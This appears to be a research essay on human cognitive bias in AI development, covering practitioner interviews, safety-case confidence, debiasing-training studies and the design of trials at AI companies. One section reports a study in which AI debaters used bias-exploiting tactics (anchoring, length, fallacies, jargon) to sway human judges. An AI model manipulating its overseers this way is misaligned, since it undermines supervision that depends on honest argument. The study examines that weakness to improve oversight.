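*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) reports interviews with people who build, manage or advise on AI systems. The interviews were mainly about social bias in AI, such as models that treat racial groups differently, but some practitioners also talked about how developers think. One said that developers want to believe in their models ("We trust them because we build them") and that this trust makes it harder to see what is wrong.

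This resembles the attachment that Borowa and colleagues suspected in software architects, but here a practitioner describes it directly, so no researcher had to infer it from a transcript. Malone-Gawu goes further than the quotations, however, when she concludes in the dissertation that participants recognised confirmation bias, anchoring and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) in their work. She had planned to interpret the interviews using ideas from cognitive science, so some of these labels may be hers rather than the participants'. The practitioner also spoke of developers in general, so the remark doesn't rule out a bias blind spot.

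The sample was small, and some participants joined on the recommendation of others. The dissertation gives the sample size as nine practitioners in the abstract, ten in a table and eleven in the introduction to the findings. The interviews can suggest what to study, but they cannot show how common any bias is among people who build AI.

One practitioner said that people can point out a bias but must still deliver the product. Another said that checking for ethical problems slows work down and comes second to meeting delivery dates. Training practitioners to notice more problems would not change these deadlines.

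### Biased judges of AI debates

People's biases could also affect safety through the methods researchers use to supervise AI. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Developers could then train models on these verdicts. Researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when an opponent is looking for flaws. But if judges fall for certain tricks, the training would reward models for using them.

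*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They were not AI researchers. Each participant read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty.

In most of the debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a bias. It might return repeatedly to an early piece of information, argue at greater length, use logical fallacies or add professional-sounding jargon. This side was right about the culprit in some debates and wrong in others. On average, the tactics shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant.

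The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an arbitrary tactic, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges. That selection was reasonable for testing whether such tactics can work at all, but it leaves open how often a model would discover them without instructions.

Of the 88 people who correctly said which side had used a tactic, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. This difference seems to favour training people to recognise bias, but recognising the tactic may not have protected anyone. People were asked about the tactic after giving their verdict, and those who already thought one side was wrong would have been more likely to call it biased.

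People were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two where the accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve.

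An AI researcher might do better than these judges on a technical question because she would know more about it. She might also do worse if one of the models argued for the answer she had hoped for. The detective stories can't settle this, because no participant had already put months of work into one of the answers.

### Bias, deadlines and missing information

Even a full record of a release decision may not reveal whether bias affected it. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use, shows why. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a template for arguing that a model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. The template sets out the judgements that a release decision would require, though it does not record a real one.

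The part they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. If these are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each, so a company would need to be 99.3% sure of every component to be 95% sure of the whole (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A researcher who claimed 99.3% for each when 97% was right would report 95% for the whole instead of 81%. Her error of about two points per component would be too small for anyone to notice in a meeting, but she would put the chance of a flaw at 5% when it was about 19%.

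If a reviewer later found that error, bias would be only one possible cause.

| Possible cause | How it could lead to the error | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | She checked the bad results for faults and accepted the good ones | She gives a lower figure when she reviews similar results without knowing which answer her team wants |
| Missing information | Nobody had run a test that would have exposed the weakness | Independent reviewers with the same documents also say 99.3% |
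| Time pressure | She meant to look into an odd result but ran out of time | She gives a lower figure after another week's work on the same results |
| Commercial incentive | She had doubts but signed because the company wanted to release | Her private estimate was lower than the one she signed |

None of this evidence is conclusive. Independent reviewers may agree with her because they share her bias. Her figure might be lower after another week because she had time to think, or because a colleague talked her out of a first impression.

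The causes can also overlap. A researcher with a financial stake in the release may come to believe what suits her, so her private estimate matches the one she signed and comparing them does not reveal the incentive. Information may be missing because she expected the model to pass and saw no need for another test. Time pressure may lead her to rely on the first figure she saw. A company's published account of its decision is unlikely to separate these causes, because that would require private estimates from before the release, a list of the tests staff considered and dropped, and a second opinion from someone who did not know what result the company wanted.

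The right remedy depends on the cause. A debiasing course might help a researcher who checks only the results she dislikes. It would do little for a researcher who already doubts the 99.3% figure and signs off anyway. She may need a manager who is willing to delay the release. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving people inside and outside the company the explicit job of finding flaws in the safety case. Someone who does this job well could question the figure without knowing whether it came from bias, haste or commercial pressure.

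## Why an effect on real research decisions is hard to show

A randomised trial could measure the effect of training without anyone having to explain why any single decision went wrong, because haste and commercial pressure should affect trained and untrained researchers about equally. Psychologists have come closest to such a trial with business students in Paris.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is using what was learned in one situation in a different one. Near transfer is improvement on new problems of the kind a course taught. The AI researcher would show it if she practised on written problems about anchoring and then did better on new ones. Far transfer is improvement in a different task and setting, with no reminder of the training. She would show it if, months after the course, she noticed in a release meeting that the early result of 1% was pulling her estimate down.

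Psychologists have argued about far transfer for about a century. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some think evidence for it is very hard to find, some think it is everywhere, and others doubt that the concept is workable. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blame the confusion on comparisons between unlike cases. They describe nine dimensions of transfer, of which three concern what people learned and six concern the context: the subject, the place, the time since the lesson, the purpose of the task, whether people work alone or together, and the format, such as writing or speech.

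The setting where people apply a lesson can therefore differ greatly from the training in one respect and hardly at all in another, so Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many key questions nobody had tested the conditions that mattered most.

### Statistics lessons and a telephone survey

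Some of the early evidence for transfer comes from teaching statistics. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a larger random sample is a better guide to the population it comes from. In one experiment, 347 adults and high school students answered questions about topics such as slot machines, basketball players and choosing a college. People with no training took account of chance or sample size in 42% of their answers, compared with 64% for people who had just had a 25-minute lesson with a demonstration and three worked examples.

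The worked examples all used things people can measure objectively, yet the lesson helped just as much with personal matters, such as whether someone will like a college. However, everyone took the test straight after the lesson, and trained people read in the instructions that the law might be useful. The lesson also had a small downside. On three problems where sample size wasn't the issue, about 16% of trained people wrongly complained that the sample was too small, compared with about 10% of untrained people.

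To see whether people would use statistics without a reminder, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. They randomly assigned each student to be called in the first or last week of term. The caller said she was conducting a survey about sport, and asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A good statistical answer is regression to the mean, because players tend to win the award after an exceptional year, which they are unlikely to repeat. Among students called in the first week, 16% gave a statistical answer, compared with 37% of those called in the last week. On a similar question about batting averages, the shares were 50% and 70%. The course made no difference on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why.

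Because the calls were randomly timed, the students questioned in the last week are unlikely to have been better to begin with, unless weaker students had dropped out by then. None of them suspected a link with the course. But the caller asked them to explain a pattern, which may have prompted them to think about it. An AI researcher reading good test results has to think of asking why they are good without such a prompt.

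Fong and colleagues also questioned 33 technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of them scientists with doctorates who had taken many statistics courses. They asked why someone who has an excellent first meal at a restaurant is usually disappointed when she returns. About 80% of the staff gave a statistical answer, compared with about 5% of students who had taken no college statistics. These scientists resemble AI researchers more than the students do, but they were attending a talk on probabilistic reasoning, which strongly hinted at a statistical answer. They also differed from the students in many ways other than their statistics courses. If AI researchers already reason this well about chance, another statistics lesson may add little.

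Other studies from the same period support the idea that people can apply general rules outside the classroom. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, reports large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) randomly assigned people to a brief lesson on weighing costs and benefits. The lesson affected both their reasoning and their behaviour, but the evidence on behaviour came from their own reports.

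### A hidden test at a business school

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, measured how debiasing training affected a decision that students did not know was a test of the training. They worked with 318 graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school that offered free training in "managerial decision-making ability". All but two students signed up. The training was *Missing*, the detective game that Morewedge and colleagues had tested in Pittsburgh. Students chose from sessions spread over 20 days and played for 80 to 100 minutes.

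In one of their regular classes, the students also worked through a version of Carter Racing, the case about the Challenger launch that Heerma van Voss and colleagues later used to train risk analysts. Each student played the leader of a motor-racing team and had to choose between racing, which risked an expensive engine failure, and withdrawing, which had a large and certain cost. The story and the payoffs make racing attractive. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and appears inconclusive, and another shows races without failures on a different scale. A student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the race-day cold, so withdrawing is the better choice.

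Different teachers ran the game sessions and the classes, and nobody told the students that the two were connected. Students who happened to play the game before working on the case formed the trained group, and the rest were the untrained group. Sellier and colleagues left out 26 students who weren't sure the case was new to them.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 108 | 182 |
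| Chose to race (worse option) | 78 (72.2%) | 107 (58.8%) |
| Chose to withdraw (better option) | 30 (27.8%) | 75 (41.2%) |

The difference between 72.2% and 58.8% is 13.4 percentage points, a reduction of about 19% relative to the untrained group (13.4 / 72.2). The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave the reduction as 29%, which doesn't match the published percentages. The version on the Association for Psychological Science's website now gives 19%.

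If the groups were otherwise alike, about 13 more students in every 100 made the better choice because of the game. Most trained students still made the worse choice. The 95% confidence interval from the published figures is about 2 to 24 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Whether the game made the difference

Students in Sellier and colleagues' study chose their own game sessions instead of being randomly assigned to them, so those who played early may have been keener or better organised. The untrained group also included 22 students who signed up for a session but never came, although excluding them did not substantially change the results.

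Trained students scored higher on a three-question test of whether people stop to check an answer that feels right (2.44 compared with 2.18 out of 3). They may have been more reflective to begin with, but they took the test after playing the game, which may have caused the difference. Either way, test scores did not predict who chose to race, and the effect of training remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for students' grades, gender, work experience and English.

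Sellier and colleagues also compared students who played shortly before the case with those who played shortly after it. If early and late players differed in ability, the gap should have narrowed as the two groups' sessions got closer together, but it widened.

| When students played | Number of students | Untrained who raced | Trained who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time, or never | 290 | 72.2% | 58.8% |
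| Within 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| Within 2 days | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| Within 1 day | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

This is good evidence against a large difference between early and late players, but the three short periods overlap, so their results aren't independent. The published statistics imply that the one-day comparison had only 14 untrained students, 12 of whom chose to race.

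The overall comparison may partly reflect differences between the students' three degree programmes, because classes worked on the case at different times. A class that did so after the last game session would have had few untrained students except those who had missed their session. The adjustments don't account for this problem, but the short periods help with it too.

It's less clear how long the effect lasted. Sellier and colleagues found no reliable difference between students who had played the game up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% of whom chose to race, and those who had played 43 to 52 days before, 63.2% of whom did. But only 57 students had the longer gap, too few to show that they did better than the untrained students. The published figures also imply that 24 of the 50 students who had played within the previous three days (48%) chose to race, compared with 83 of the 132 who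 had played earlier (63%). That difference could be due to chance, but the effect may have been strongest in the first few days after playing.

The students' written reasons give some evidence of how the game helped. Two people who did not know which students had played it counted the arguments for and against racing. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not reliably more against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). They also paid no more attention to temperature, the crucial evidence in the case. So the game may have made the arguments for racing less persuasive without making students better at finding arguments against it. But the students wrote their reasons after deciding, so they may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

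Training might instead have made students more cautious, which would have led to the better choice here because the safer option was right. Sellier and colleagues tested this by adjusting for students' confidence, and the effect of training was then barely significant (p = 0.047). But confidence isn't the same as willingness to take risks, since a person can be very sure that withdrawing is wise. A better check would be a second case that looks equally worrying at first, but in which a full comparison of the data shows that racing is safe.

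### From a classroom to an AI company

Sellier and colleagues call their study a field experiment because the students were in an ordinary class and didn't know that anyone was measuring their bias. But their decisions were still part of a classroom exercise and had no consequences outside it. The table uses Barnett and Ceci's six context dimensions to compare how far the training had to carry over in Paris with how far it would have to at an AI company.

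| Context | Paris study | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | From fraud at a drug company to motor racing | From examples on a course to tests of an AI model |
| Place | From a computer laboratory to a classroom at the same school | From a training room to the office |
| Time | Up to 52 days | Months or years |
| Purpose | From a game to a class exercise | From a course to a decision with real consequences |
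| People | Alone both times | From individual practice to a team decision |
| Format | From game choices and short problems to a written case | From exercises to test results, messages and meetings |

In the Paris study, the subject changed between training and test about as much as it would at an AI company. The other changes were smaller than they would be at a company, particularly the change in purpose, since the students' careers and months of work didn't depend on the race. It is encouraging that the training carried over at all to such a different problem, but the study can't show that it would still work when the other changes are larger.

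Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for debiasing studies that tested either retention, meaning they measured bias at least two weeks after training, or far transfer. They counted a study as testing far transfer only if it measured a change in behaviour in a realistic situation outside the training, without people's knowledge. Twelve articles qualified. All 12 tested retention, but only the one by Sellier and colleagues also tested far transfer. The review excluded six articles that tested only near transfer.

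Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that debiasing training substantially improves real decisions. That conclusion is fair, but one of their arguments for it is mistaken. The 19% in the Paris study is the relative reduction in the share of students who chose to race, but they read it as the share who showed transfer and consider it low. Nobody knows which students used what they had learned, because 28% of untrained students also chose not to race. The best estimate is that training changed the decision for about 13% of all students, or 19% of those who would otherwise have raced.

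They suggest, more convincingly, that the game may have taught only a narrow trick for testing hypotheses and left the wider habit of favouring one's own beliefs unchanged. Even so, a trick that people use unprompted on an unfamiliar problem could be worth teaching. The AI researcher might use it to look for evidence against her explanation of the fifth set, even if she kept reading news that suited her politics.

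The count of one study also depends on how Korteling and colleagues searched. They left out studies that aimed to improve reasoning more broadly, including later work by Fong and Nisbett, and they acknowledge that their search may have missed studies that described debiasing in other terms. Unsuccessful studies may also have gone unpublished. Korteling and colleagues would like to see follow-ups of at least a year.

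### What makes research decisions hard to score

Carter Racing has a right answer because the people who wrote the case built one in. Release decisions rarely have an agreed answer. Two careful researchers can accept that a model helps with 4% of harmful requests and disagree about whether that is low enough. A company could ask a panel of experts to judge each decision, but the panel would sometimes be wrong, which would make a real effect look smaller. If the panel wrongly judged one decision in five, regardless of who had made it, then:

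observed difference = true difference × (1 − 2 × 0.2)

A true difference of 13.4 points would appear as 8 points, so a trial would need about three times as many people to detect it.

Tracking what happens after each release wouldn't reliably show whether training improved safety decisions, because failures may appear late or never, and they may be too rare to compare between groups. If training reduced the share of releases that lead to a serious incident from 5% to 3%, researchers would need about 1,500 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

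Judging decisions by their results would also invite outcome bias. If one model in 20 has a serious fault, someone who approves every model without reading the test results will be right 95% of the time. Anyone who judges these decisions should therefore see what the researcher knew at the time, without learning what happened next. This is hard to arrange after a well-known failure because the judges may already know the outcome, as do students who recognise the Challenger disaster in Carter Racing.

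A researcher's safety decisions are also rarely alike. In spring, the AI researcher might decide whether a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are adequate. In autumn, she might choose which tests to run on a different model, with a larger team and less time. If the second decision is better, the course may have helped, or the task may have been easier. The students in Paris all received the same case, so nobody had to allow for differences between tasks.

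People who work together talk about what they have learned, so a trained researcher may warn an untrained colleague who is checking only the results he dislikes. That would be good for the company but would make the training look less effective, because the control group would improve too. If untrained colleagues got half the benefit, the difference between the groups would shrink by half. Experimenters could avoid much of this by assigning whole teams to the training or control group, ideally teams that seldom work together.

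Relying on volunteers also limits what a study can show. A company could randomly assign volunteers to take the course now or later, but the results would apply only to people willing to take it. Those who think they have nothing to learn might benefit more than the volunteers, or they might ignore the lessons. The Paris study had less of this problem because nearly every student signed up. An AI company might have to make the course compulsory to get similar participation, and people may respond differently to a compulsory course.

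### How many people a trial would need

A company could train half of its teams in January and the other half in July, and test everyone in between. Everyone would eventually get the course, so the company would avoid CFAR's problem of having to turn away people who wanted to attend. A computer should choose which half starts in January, to prevent keen teams from going first. The July teams could have an unrelated lesson of the same length in the meantime.

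The results from Paris give a rough idea of how many people the trial would need. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the shares who make the worse choice, and p̄ is their average. With p₁ = 0.722 and p₂ = 0.588, the formula gives 197 people per group.

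That number assumes that people's decisions are independent. Teammates often aren't independent, because they share a manager, habits and information. If whole teams have the same training, each extra teammate therefore adds less information than a person from another team would. The formula for the adjustment is:

multiplier = 1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The trial would then need about 374 people in each group. Rounded up to whole teams, that is 38 teams per group and 760 people overall. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and if it were 0.2, each group would need about 552 people.

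A trial that trained individuals would need fewer participants than one that trained whole teams if none of the benefit spread between colleagues. But if untrained people picked up more than about 27% of the benefit from trained colleagues, the difference between the groups would shrink enough that training whole teams would need fewer participants.

Even 374 per group may be too few, because the 13.4-point difference in the Paris study could be an overestimate. If the true difference was 13.4 points, that study, with 182 trained and 108 untrained students, had only about a 64% chance of finding a significant result. Significant results from studies with limited power tend to exaggerate the effect, because a study is more likely to reach significance when chance inflates the difference it measures. The effect might also be weaker at work, where researchers have more at stake. A sensible plan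 would allow for an effect half the size of the one in Paris.

Studying more decisions per person would reduce the number of people needed. The table shows how many people each group would need if each person made one decision or five. It assumes a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person and 0.1 between decisions by teammates.

| Design | People per group, for a 13.4-point effect | People per group, for a 6.7-point effect |
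|---|---|---|
| Individual training, one decision each | 197 | 748 |
| Individual training, five decisions each | 71 | 269 |
| Whole teams of ten, one decision each | 374 | 1,421 |
| Whole teams of ten, five decisions each | 248 | 942 |

Measuring five decisions per person instead of one cuts the number of people needed by 64% when people are trained individually, but by only 34% when whole teams are trained together. More decisions average out a person's lucky guesses and lapses of attention, but not what a team has in common. After a few decisions each, recruiting more teams is usually better than measuring more decisions.

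A trial of this size would probably need several AI companies to cooperate, and they might be reluctant to let outsiders see how their staff make safety decisions. People would also leave or change teams during the trial. If one in five did, each group would have to start with about 468 people to finish with 374. The main analysis should count everyone who stays in the trial as part of their original group, even if they miss the course, because those who miss it may be the busiest or the least interested. A third group that used a required step such as a premortem would show whether training is worth choosing over a change in procedure, but would require 38 more teams.

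### Planted flaws, blind ratings and repeated decisions

Real release decisions are hard to score, so researchers could give people realistic tasks that have a right answer. For example, they could plant a flaw in an evaluation report and see who finds it. In one report, the scoring software might count harmful answers as refusals, which would make the model look safer than it is. In another, it might count polite refusals as harmful answers, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

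The trial would need both kinds of report, as well as reports with no flaw, to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. The invented figures below show how these results could differ for a team that wants its model to pass.

| | Untrained | More suspicious after training | Less biased after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw that makes the model look too safe | 30% | 45% | 50% |
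| Finds a flaw that makes the model look too dangerous | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Objects to a sound report | 10% | 25% | 10% |

The untrained researchers are twice as likely to find a flaw when they dislike the result. In the middle column, training makes them find more flaws of both kinds, but the 30-point gap remains and they object to more sound reports. In the last column, the gap shrinks to 10 points without a rise in false alarms. If a trial used only reports that made the model look too safe, the people running it could easily mistake suspicion for reduced bias.

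Planting flaws in a report works best if people think the report is real, but a team might then act on it before anyone tells them about the flaws. Someone senior would have to know where every flaw was and correct it before the team made any decision. Staff could agree in advance to occasional hidden tests without knowing when they would happen. If staff normally use AI models to check reports, whoever runs the trial would have to decide whether to allow this. Allowing it would make the results depend partly on how good the models were at finding flaws, but banning it would make the task less like people's normal work.

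Experts could also rate the reasons researchers write down for real decisions, without knowing who has had the training. This works even if nobody knows the right decision, because the raters can look for double standards, such as a team that reruns only its bad results. Raters can do this kind of work consistently. In the Paris study, the two raters' average counts had an estimated reliability of 0.93 for arguments in favour of racing and 0.90 for arguments against. Fong and colleagues had four people classify 300 answers as statistical or not and as good or poor, and all four agreed on 86% of them.

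But, as with the software architects, a course may change how people explain their decisions more than how they make them. Raters might also recognize the course's language in those explanations and work out who had taken it. To reduce these problems, researchers could ask people to record their reasons before they announce a decision, and remove the course's phrases from these records before raters read them. They could also compare the records with a log of which tests the team reran, to check whether the team examined good and bad results equally closely.

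Giving each person several reports over a few months would show whether training has a lasting effect and provide more data per person. Different people should get the reports in different orders, in case some reports are harder than others. But anyone who finds one planted flaw will probably look for more, trained or not, so researchers should mix the flawed reports with many sound ones and reveal the answers only at the end. They should also analyze the results from each person's first report separately, because each person reads only that one before having any reason to suspect a test.
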